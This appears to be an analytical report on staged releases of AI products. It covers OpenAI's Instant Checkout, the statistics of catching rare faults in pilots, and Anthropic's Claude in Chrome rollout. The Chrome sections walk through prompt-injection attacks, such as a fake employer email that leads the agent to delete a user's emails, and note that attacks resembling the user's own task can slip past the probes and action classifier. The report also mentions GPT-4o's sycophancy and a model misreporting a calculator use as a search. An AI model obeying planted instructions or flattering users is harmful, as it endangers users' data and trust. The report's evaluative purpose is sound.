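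OpenAI scaled the feature back in March 2026, less than six months after launch. The Information first reported that purchases would move from ChatGPT's product listings into individual companies' apps, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the move to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products.

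The protocol survived, but merchants now use it to send OpenAI their product lists and promotions. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and several other large retailers have connected to it. Buyers complete purchases from Shopify merchants on the merchant's own site, in a browser window inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's later shopping features have mostly helped people choose products. *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), OpenAI's Croatian-language release notes, lists virtual try-on for clothes and saved favourites among the October 2026 additions.

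### What the limited launch revealed

A person familiar with the project told The Information that people researched products in ChatGPT but seldom bought them there. Etsy did not see a large volume of sales either, its spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026), although ChatGPT's recommendations sent visitors to Etsy's own site. In a March 2026 survey by the research company Forrester, adults who regularly used AI systems to search said they used them least for completing purchases.

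Low sales could partly reflect how few merchants took part, but Walmart's figures are harder to explain this way. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that products sold inside ChatGPT had a conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) three times lower than products that required shoppers to click through to Walmart's site. According to PPC Land's account of the same interview, Danker said that shoppers feared getting five separate boxes when they wanted everything in one delivery, and that many already had other items in a Walmart basket.

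The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the products on sale inside ChatGPT may have differed from those that required a click. Walmart also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace Instant Checkout with its own shopping assistant, Sparky. Still, the explanation fits Instant Checkout's design, which allowed only one item per purchase. That suits buying a handmade vase from Etsy better than doing a week's household shopping. Launching with Etsy may therefore have hidden a problem that became obvious at Walmart.

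Signing up merchants was also slow, though published counts of the Shopify merchants that had gone live disagree. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites The Information's figure of only a dozen, but adds that Shopify itself had put the number closer to 30, and rising, a month earlier. The lower figure apparently comes from Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, who spoke at an investor conference on 3 March. According to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, he was counting merchants that sold through AI tools in general, not only ChatGPT. This makes the disagreement worse, because a count covering more tools should be higher. Both figures are far below the million merchants OpenAI had promised.

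Adding a retailer evidently took more than the single line of code. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had to bring in each retailer individually and in February still had no system for collecting and passing on state sales taxes. Finkelstein said the delay was on the AI companies' side. Futurism points out that a shop also has to keep prices and stock up to date across its whole range and handle refunds, cancellations and fraud. Forrester found that AI systems sometimes showed out-of-stock items, or exclusive products that the retailer had never meant to sell there.

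Many retailers also did not want to hand over the checkout, where they offer coupons, apply loyalty points and suggest extra purchases, such as a cable for a television. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the research company Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer without this contact with shoppers becomes a "commodity-based business". Gap's technology chief complained about the protocol itself, telling CNBC that a rival standard backed by Google gives merchants more control over the shopping experience, according to Forrester.

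Under the new arrangement, retailers have taken much of this control back. Walmart's app in ChatGPT supports Walmart accounts, its loyalty programme and its own payments. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns ChatGPT Into a Platform Play*, Walmart keeps control of customer data and the transaction while reaching ChatGPT's users. Instacart and Lowe's send buyers to their own websites to pay. Shopify doesn't require its merchants to build a ChatGPT app, Digiday reports, and distributes their product data automatically. The change costs OpenAI some of the commission it had hoped to earn.

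None of these problems is a safety fault. Even if no attacker could have misused OpenAI's checkout, shoppers would still have wanted one delivery and retailers would still have wanted their customers back. The weak sales also mean that Instant Checkout produced less evidence about safety than its large potential audience suggests, because attackers had few purchases to interfere with.

The small start did save OpenAI and its partners some work, because they discovered the design's weaknesses before thousands of merchants had come to depend on it. But they could have learned some of this with less effort by asking retailers beforehand, and then used the staged release to confirm it. In October 2025, only weeks after the launch, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature would need live stock levels, coupons, loyalty programmes and collection from stores.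 Meta had also phased out its checkout inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent buyers back to merchants' websites, according to PPC Land.

### The gatekeeping objection

A developer that chooses its launch partners also influences which companies find customers. Six months after third-party ChatGPT apps launched, app makers interviewed by Bloomberg described a sluggish start. Bloomberg Law reported that the integrations were hidden away. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps* summarises further complaints that the apps had brought partners little traffic, that some companies received little data on how people used their apps, and that some found the approval process slow.

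OpenAI was not responsible for everything on this list. Partners limited what their apps could do, partly to keep customer relationships and payments in their own hands. Some also found customers reluctant to give an AI assistant their card details. Slow approval may result from careful review or from having too few reviewers. The published complaints come from interviews, and the summaries don't include how many companies shared each one. An OpenAI spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve developers' experience and said it was working on this.

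The objection is stronger where ChatGPT recommends apps. At the October 2025 launch, it could suggest Zillow when a user talked about buying a home. In December OpenAI was experimenting with suggestions based on the conversation, users' preferences and patterns of app use, and said that popular apps might get a more prominent place. An app with a three-month head start has had more time to attract users. If past use influences recommendations, its lead could grow even after anyone can publish. OpenAI has not released figures that would show whether this happened.

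Instant Checkout raised a similar concern. OpenAI said it did not favour products with the feature in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI's reason was that this improved the user's experience. A merchant still waiting to join could nevertheless lose a sale to an identical offer from one already connected, and OpenAI earned a fee on completed purchases.

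Competition authorities have begun to act on access, though in a case about AI assistants' access to a platform rather than outside tools' access to an assistant. The European Commission is investigating whether Meta broke EU law by blocking rival AI companies from offering their assistants on WhatsApp. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that regulators worried users would be left with Meta's own chatbot. Meta offered to admit rivals for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

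On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp within five working days, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). It was the Commission's first interim order of this kind since 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

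The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified shutting rivals out, as MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. A developer could make a similar argument for keeping outside tools waiting during a staged release. The case is only partly comparable, though, because it concerns assistants offered through a messaging service rather than tools offered through an assistant. Meta had also withdrawn access that rivals already had, while a launch partner programme delays access to something new. A short delay with a published end date would be easier to defend than an exclusion without one.

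Supporters of staged launches can answer that a developer with a small team can't give 300 companies individual help, and that others can avoid the mistakes early partners make. OpenAI also published its Apps SDK and a draft of its app guidelines on the day the pilots launched, so others could start building apps before they could publish them. In September 2026 it introduced a redesigned submission process with clearer feedback and said it was improving how ChatGPT ranks and recommends plugins, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. These changes address several of the complaints from March, although the report gives no figures for approval times or traffic.

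Anthropic has adopted firmer rules for its connector directory. It says that a listing is free and requires no negotiated contract, and that every connector goes through the same review, with no faster route for favoured companies. The wait depends on the length of the queue. The company does not recommend one connector over another, and it says that it "does not co-build branded products or agents" on its Claude platform with individual partners.

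Under the same policy, Anthropic normally expects developers to work from its documentation and gives no individual advice on building a connector, but it makes an exception for strategic partnerships with launch partners and companies it calls "ecosystem anchors". Anthropic starts these partnerships itself, based on what it thinks users need. In rare cases, its partnerships team can agree exceptions to the standard directory terms. A company that Anthropic hasn't invited can submit its connector for the ordinary review but can't apply for a partnership.

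## What a small release can and cannot detect

A developer may release a feature to a small group first to find its faults while they can hurt few people. Whether it finds a fault depends on how often the fault occurs, how much the group uses the feature, and how many of the people affected notice and report it. A month-long release to a thousand users is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones.

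### The chance that a fault appears

Suppose a fault occurs in each session with probability p, independently of the other sessions. The probability that it occurs in none of n sessions is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, p × n. If that number is three, the chance is 95%, so a developer needs about 3/p sessions to be 95% sure of seeing the fault. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule in reverse. If none of n patients has had a complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence, for n above 30).

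Suppose a developer gives an assistant with a booking tool to 1,000 users, the same number Anthropic admitted to its first browser pilot. Each user runs five sessions a day for 30 days, for a total of 150,000 sessions. After full release, 10 million users will run 50 million sessions a day. The table shows the chance of seeing faults of different frequencies in the pilot, first if every occurrence is detected and then if users notice and report only one in ten.

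| Fault rate | Chance it occurs in the pilot | Chance someone reports it | Incidents per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 sessions | Over 99.9% | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 95% | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 26% | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 5 million | 3% | 0.3% | 10 |

A pilot with no incidents is thus compatible with 1,000 incidents a day later on. If users report one incident in ten, and the developer knows only that nobody reported any, the developer can't rule out 10,000 a day.

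One in ten may be optimistic. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic accidentally began sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made some answers worse. That is 400 times as frequent as a fault of 1 in 50,000, but the company did not fix the routing until 4 September. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, early complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. The company's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

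Even when testers report a problem, engineers may misjudge it. In October 2018 Microsoft paused a Windows 10 update after two days because some users had lost files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the reported losses at one in 10,000 installations. Volunteer testers had described the same problem months earlier. Engineers read those reports but thought they described a milder bug that didn't delete files, according to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*.

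The reporting rate also varies with the kind of fault. A diner whose assistant booked the wrong date will find out at the restaurant. Someone whose assistant forwarded their emails to an attacker may never find out, so pilots are likely to undercount successful attacks more than ordinary mistakes.

### How many incidents a small release prevents

Finding a fault is only half of the purpose. The other half is to limit the damage while the developer waits for reports and prepares a fix. The expected number of incidents before the fix is roughly

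k/q + λpL

where k is the number of reports the developer needs before it acts, q the chance that someone reports an incident, λ the number of sessions per day, and L the number of days from the last needed report to the fix.

The average number of incidents before the developer starts work on a fix does not depend on the size of the release. If users report one incident in ten and the developer acts on the first report, it takes ten incidents on average to get that report. A small release reduces only the number of incidents that happen while engineers work on the fix. If a fault occurs in 1 in 50,000 sessions and takes a week to fix, a pilot with 5,000 sessions a day will have an average of 0.7 incidents during that week, while a release with 50 million sessions a day will have 7,000.

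A pilot causes fewer incidents, but it also takes longer to reveal the fault. At full scale, the ten incidents would happen within about 15 minutes. The pilot group would have one incident every ten days and need 100 days to produce ten, so a 30-day pilot will probably end before anyone reports the fault. If it does, the developer will release the feature to everyone and the 7,000 incidents will happen anyway.

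Intermediate stages help a developer find rarer faults before full release. To be 95% sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 5 million sessions, a developer needs 15 million sessions, which would take the pilot group more than eight years. A second stage with 100,000 users reaches that number in 30 days, and a week's delay in fixing the fault would again lead to only 0.7 incidents on average. Each stage can be much larger than the one before because the earlier stage has probably exposed the more common faults. If a developer goes straight from 1,000 users to 10 million, the larger group may encounter faults that an intermediate stage could have caught.

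### Canary releases in ordinary software

Software companies have worked this way for years and call it a canary release. As Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the method, engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version for a limited time. They compare the results with those from the rest of the traffic, which serves as a control, to help them decide whether to continue the release.

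In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This limits the damage, but engineers watching the whole service might mistake the failures for ordinary noise. They have to record errors separately for each version, which makes the difference obvious. Google advises against replacing the old version entirely and comparing errors before and after, because usage also changes over time. A difference in errors between Sunday and Monday, for example, may come mostly from people using the service for leisure one day and work the next.

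Google also suggests changing the measurements as the canary grows. In a small first stage, engineers look for obvious signs of trouble such as crashes and failed requests. Subtler measures need more traffic, so engineers can add them in a larger stage.

Without a control group, even a large early release can miss small changes. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, write from experience at Microsoft that monitoring in an ordinary staged rollout can typically detect only large changes reliably, such as a shift of 10% or more in the crash rate. They recommend giving the new version to a random half of the users at each stage. Holidays, news events and other software updates then affect both halves equally, and engineers can often detect changes of less than 1%.

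Much of this carries over to AI tools, but their failures are harder to detect. A program can count the error codes a web server returns when it fails, but a booking for the wrong day produces no error code. Someone has to decide in advance to check for wrong dates and find a way to recognise them.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with their doubts and anger. The company had run its usual evaluations and a small randomised test, whose users seemed to like the new version. Nobody was measuring sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday and the problem was clear by Sunday. More test users would not have helped much, since the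 fault was not rare.

### Repeated sessions by the same people

The detection formula treats all 150,000 sessions as independent, but they come from only 1,000 people. A user tends to have the same calendar, language settings and habits in every session. If a user's first ten sessions go well, the eleventh probably will too, so the developer learns less from it than from a new user's first session.

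Suppose the booking tool fails only for people with an unusual calendar setting, which one user in 5,000 has, and fails in one in ten of their sessions. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 50,000, but the pilot can reveal the fault only if it includes at least one such user. With 1,000 people, the chance of that is 18%, not 95%.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of sessions per user, and ρ measures how similar one user's sessions are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In this example m is 150 and ρ is about 0.1, so the design effect is 15.9. The 150,000 sessions are therefore equivalent to about 9,400 independent ones. That gives a detection chance of 17%, close to the exact answer.

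When Anthropic's routing error sent a user's request to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse month than the average user. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses the same problem of correlated results in assessing safety-critical software, including that of self-driving cars.

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people and observe each for less time. If 30,000 users tried the booking tool for one day, they would also run 150,000 sessions, but the chance of catching the calendar fault would be 91%. However, λ would be higher, so a week's delay in fixing a fault of 1 in 50,000 would mean 21 incidents instead of 0.7. A one-day trial would also miss faults that take time to develop. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that appeared only after a session had been idle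 for more than an hour. From then on the software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude forgetful. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

### Unusual users and absent attackers

Xia and colleagues list early adopters, bloggers, system administrators and developers among the people who volunteer for early versions. These volunteers write more precise reports, which raises q, but they also use software differently from most users. If a fault affects only one group of users, a pilot with few of them will probably miss it, and a pilot with none of them cannot detect it, however long it lasts. For example, when Anthropic opened Cowork only to subscribers with a Mac, those users could not have found a fault that occurs only on Windows.

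A random sample of customers would solve this problem, though it would not attract the attackers. Developers of AI features could draw one more often than they do.

In the invented example, the pilot includes one in 10,000 of the eventual users. A web page with planted instructions that would reach 20,000 users of the finished product would reach two in the pilot. Few attackers would go to much trouble for two victims. An attacker with a good method also has a reason to save it, because using it during the pilot would give the developer time to respond. Attackers similarly left open registries largely alone until some had grown large.

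This means p itself can rise with the size of the release. Suppose successful attacks affect one session in 5 million during the pilot and one in 50,000 after full release. Sessions per day grow by a factor of 10,000, but successful attacks grow by a factor of a million, from one every 1,000 days to 1,000 a day. The pilot would have a 3% chance of producing even one successful attack. A longer pilot or a better sample wouldn't change the conclusion much, because the attacks the pilot is supposed to measure have not started.

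### Testing without waiting for users

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, provides attacks to study when there are no real attackers. The probability p of a successful attack in a session is the share of sessions in which someone attacks, multiplied by the attack success rate. Testers can measure the success rate directly. If an attack works one time in ten, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one success. But red-teaming doesn't measure the share of sessions with an attack, and testers can only try the attacks they think of.

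In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each question, rather than asking each question once. This probability is often small but not zero. As the number of questions grew, the highest probabilities rose in a regular way, so the researchers could fit a line through the ten highest values and extend it to a much larger set of questions. Forecasts for 90,000 questions, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

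That is accurate enough to warn a developer that failures may appear later even if a test found none. But Jones and colleagues assumed that the later questions would resemble the earlier ones, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

Another shortcut is to make the rare event more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting them to calculate how often the real model would produce them. This can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, a developer who waited for such an answer to appear would need about 30,000 samples. The method estimates the risk for a given input, so the developer still has to know which inputs to worry about.

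In shadow testing, engineers run the new version on copies of real requests without showing users its answers. OpenAI does this with old conversations. It removes the last reply, has the new model write a new one, and uses another model to check the result for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method covered about 1.3 million conversations and that its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. A bad reply harms nobody here, so the incident formula doesn't apply.

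The rule of three still applies. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and says the method would probably miss, for example, a fault that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations. It continues to use red-teaming for such rare faults.

Replaying conversations is particularly difficult when they involve tools, because the replay could repeat real actions, such as booking a table. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic to a billing system could charge real customers. In a test with coding agents, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Once this model had enough information about the original session, a program used to tell imitation runs from real ones did no better than chance.

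OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 also involved a tool. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. A new tool poses a further problem because no past conversations contain requests for it.

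### Automatic stop rules

Shadow tests and red-teaming reduce the number of faults that reach users. A stop rule limits the damage from the rest by shortening L. It specifies in advance which measurements will halt a release, so a program can apply it without waiting for a meeting. In the example, a fault of 1 in 50,000 causes 7,000 incidents at full scale if the developer needs a week to respond. The same fault causes about 42 if software switches the feature off within an hour of the last needed report.

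*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors updates at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It collects signs of trouble such as crashes and restarts, works out which of the hundreds of daily updates probably caused them, and stops that update. One part analyzes the hour before and the hour after each update. Another covers 30 days and catches slower problems, including one that became visible more than 32 hours after the update.

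Over eight months, Gandalf detected 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. No such update caused a major outage in that time. About one alarm in 13 was false, which seems acceptable when the alternative is an outage.

These results depend on signals that a computer can recognise. For a booking tool, a developer could count failed calls, bookings that users cancel within minutes, and confirmation requests that users refuse. A sudden rise in any of these would justify a pause. These counts would not reveal an attack that silently copies emails, but it might be revealed by a rule that blocks tools from sending data to unfamiliar addresses.

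A written rule can also keep an optimistic developer from discounting warnings. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against good test scores and released the update because of the scores. It has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when the measurements look good. This rule is harder to automate than one based on measurements, and someone still has to decide how much concern justifies blocking a release.

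### When the model changes between stages

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so an engineer can reproduce a bug from one good report and confirm the repair. A language model may fail on a request once and then handle it correctly fifty times. If a request triggers a fault in 1% of attempts, the engineer needs about 300 attempts without a fault after a repair to be 95% sure the rate has fallen below 1%.

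Developers also update models during a staged release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a pilot of a few months could easily include one. If the developer in the example replaces the model halfway through, only 75,000 of the 150,000 sessions test the version that will go to everyone. The chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 50,000 sessions with that version falls from 95% to 78%, and the earlier sessions may have revealed faults that no longer exist.

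Changes to the harness have the same effect. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that each made it worse for some users. One introduced the bug in idle sessions, one lowered the default amount of reasoning, and one told the model to write shorter replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now plans waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. Google gives stricter advice for canaries, which is to test only one change at a time.

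Discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful if the new version is nearly the same as the old. Researchers who assess self-driving cars have tried to work out how much of that evidence they can keep. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet starts small and grows as failure-free driving supports stronger predictions about the period ahead. It also cites methods for carrying confidence through a software change, assuming the change is an improvement.

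Evidence from earlier conditions can add only modest confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a car moves to easier conditions, where adverse situations make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free tests in the new conditions, confidence in the car's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the old conditions raises it only to 89.9%.

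AI developers often can't assume that a change is an improvement. When OpenAI simulated its staff's use of coding agents before releasing GPT-5.5, the new model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A pilot that found no problems with GPT-5.4 would have been poor evidence about GPT-5.5.

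## Claude in Chrome from pilot to general availability

Anthropic changed the model several times during the staged release of Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. The company gave 1,000 users access in August 2025 and declared the product generally available a year later. It also published attack success rates, the share of test attacks that made the model do what the attacker wanted. These fell from 23.6% to almost zero, but Anthropic also kept changing the test, and results from the latest version suggest that those from November 2025 understated the risk.

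Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read the open page, click links, type text and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to. For example, it can book a table through a restaurant's ordinary website, without a booking tool or an MCP server. The same access makes prompt injection dangerous, because text planted on one page could lead the model to act in the user's email.

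### The first thousand users

The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) asked for trusted testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial, adult and piracy websites. Claude had to ask before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users could choose an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked with fewer interruptions but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

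Anthropic had already run its own attacks on the extension, using 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. Claude read it while processing the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking. Across all the cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. The tests ran in autonomous mode, so they don't measure how much the usual confirmations would have helped.

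Four further kinds of attack were specific to browsers, including form fields that people can't see and instructions in a page's address or tab title. The new safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tests. With 30 tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three.

Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea. An attacker can also try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 70%. Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for a general release and said it wanted to get "much closer to zero" first.

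### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Three weeks later, Anthropic let in ten times as many people. The table's 2025 dates come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who had access | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First version |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
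| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs; Sonnet 4.5 as the default model |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers (beta) | Scheduled tasks; approval of a whole plan at once |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans (beta) | Link to Claude Code; site controls for companies |
| August 2026 | All paid plans (general availability) | Automatic approval of actions |

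The release notes for the two September expansions list new features but no attack rates, so outsiders can't tell how much further Anthropic had reduced them by then. The company also changed the product each time it admitted more people, and on 15 October it switched the default model again, this time to Haiku 4.5, so a rise in failures that month would have been hard to trace to one cause.

Every paying subscriber had access by 18 December, so general availability eight months later had less effect on who could use the extension than on what Claude could do without asking.

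### The November test

Anthropic published results from a new test when it opened the beta to all Max subscribers. An automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining injection techniques already known to work. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of those the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | New safeguards |
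|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards lowered the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4 and adding the new safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. Sonnet 4.5, which became the default during the pilot, did no better than Sonnet 4. Anthropic's headline figure of 1.4% applied only to people who chose Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5, the default since October, had a rate of 2.4%.

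According to the Opus 4.5 system card, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each attack had succeeded. Anthropic says this grader missed almost no successful attacks but could count some failed ones as successes, so the true rates in this test may have been slightly lower. Anthropic still described a rate of around 1% as a "meaningful risk".

### Training, probes and the action classifier

By August 2026, an attack on Claude in Chrome had to get past three defences. For example, a user might ask Claude to draft replies to their emails, and one email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker.

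Claude may recognise the instruction and ignore it, because Anthropic uses adversarial training, giving the model simulated web pages that contain attacks and rewarding it for refusing to comply. The attacks come from a growing library. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists the library's sources as automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works against a current model, the company adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards.

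Probes are trained detectors that scan what a tool returns before Claude acts on it. Here, a probe would scan the email's text, and if it detected a likely attack, Claude would get a warning to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user.

If Claude tried to forward the emails anyway, an action classifier would compare this step with the user's original request. Drafting replies doesn't require sending old messages to a stranger, so the classifier should block the forwarding. This mechanism comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic calls it auto mode.

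Anthropic expects the probes and the classifier to fail independently because the probes inspect incoming content and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. This separation probably helps, but an attack that closely resembles the user's own task might get past both. For example, if a user asked Claude to send a contract to a colleague and a planted note gave a false address for that colleague, the resulting action would look much like the one requested.

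### Fewer questions for the user

During the pilot, users normally approved risky actions themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic made the extension's side panel part of Cowork, where software now approves most actions by default. An action classifier reviews steps such as submitting a form or sending a message. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that Claude still asks before some irreversible or costly actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users can switch back to approving every action.

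Anthropic also lifted the pilot's block on financial sites, which Claude can now open with the user's permission, according to the company's guide *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. But the guide strongly advises users not to let Claude manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or work in accounts with sensitive company data. Adult and piracy sites remain blocked. Companies on the Enterprise plan have to turn the extension on themselves.

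Automatic approval may be safer than approval by a user who clicks "yes" without reading. But users make such mistakes one at a time, whereas an attacker who finds a weakness in the classifier can use it against everyone who relies on it.

### Why the published rates do not form one series

Anthropic's tests changed across the results it reported before and after adding safeguards, so those results do not necessarily show a steady improvement. The table shows how the tests changed.

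| Published | Attacks | Grader | Success rate, before and after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6%, then 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Known techniques, 100 attempts per environment | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5: 8.0%, then 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Known techniques, 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios | A program | Opus 4.6: 0.49%, then 0.08% |
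| August 2026 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | A program | Opus 4.5: 17.6%, then 16.7%; Opus 5: 3.8%, then 0% |

An attack success rate can differ more than threefold depending on whether it is calculated per attempt or per scenario. Anthropic reports in the system card for Opus 4.6 that, in the February test, 5.06% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, but at least one attempt succeeded in 16.20% of scenarios. The percentage of attempts is useful for comparing defences, but a user facing a persistent attacker may care more about the percentage of scenarios.

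Rates that count only the attacks a model encountered can also mislead, because a model's score does not improve when it avoids an attack by never opening the poisoned email. In the August 2026 test, fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the newer models, but a higher share of the attacks that reached it succeeded.

The models' settings differed too. Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, but had to leave it on in 2026 because users can't disable it for Fable 5. Extended thinking can greatly raise or lower the share of attacks that succeed. In the red-teamers' test, before safeguards were applied, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17.8% without it.

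### What a rate of 1.4% missed

Opus 4.5 had a rate of 1.4% in November 2025 and 16.7% in August 2026, both times with the strongest safeguards available in November. Changes in settings and grading may explain some of this twelvefold gap, but the new attacks probably explain most of it, because the safeguards helped much less against them. The safeguards stopped more than four in five otherwise successful attacks in November, but the probes stopped only about one in twenty of those by the professional red-teamers.

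The results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic treats as interchangeable on such tests, make the same point with fewer complications. Anthropic tested both models with thinking on and in the Cowork harness. No attack succeeded against Fable 5 on the first test, even without probes or classifiers, but Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 29.7% on the red-teamers' test, also without safeguards. A developer who ran only the first test could have concluded that the model needed no further protection.

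The November attacker combined techniques and could make 100 attempts, but it drew on techniques that Anthropic and the safeguards' designers already knew. A developer that requires a rate below 2% on such a test learns whether its defences work against familiar attacks, but not how well they will work against new ones. Anthropic has not published a threshold that Claude in Chrome had to meet at any stage, though it said the November improvements informed its decision to open the beta.

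The 16.7% figure doesn't measure the danger to ordinary users either. The Opus 5 system card describes a version of the harder test with ten attempts in each of 129 environments, which were chosen so that the model always sees the attack. Real attackers usually can't practise against the exact situation they will meet, and repeated attempts may expose them. Still, Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans within a month of the November test, and those users probably had weaker protection than the 1.4% figure suggested.

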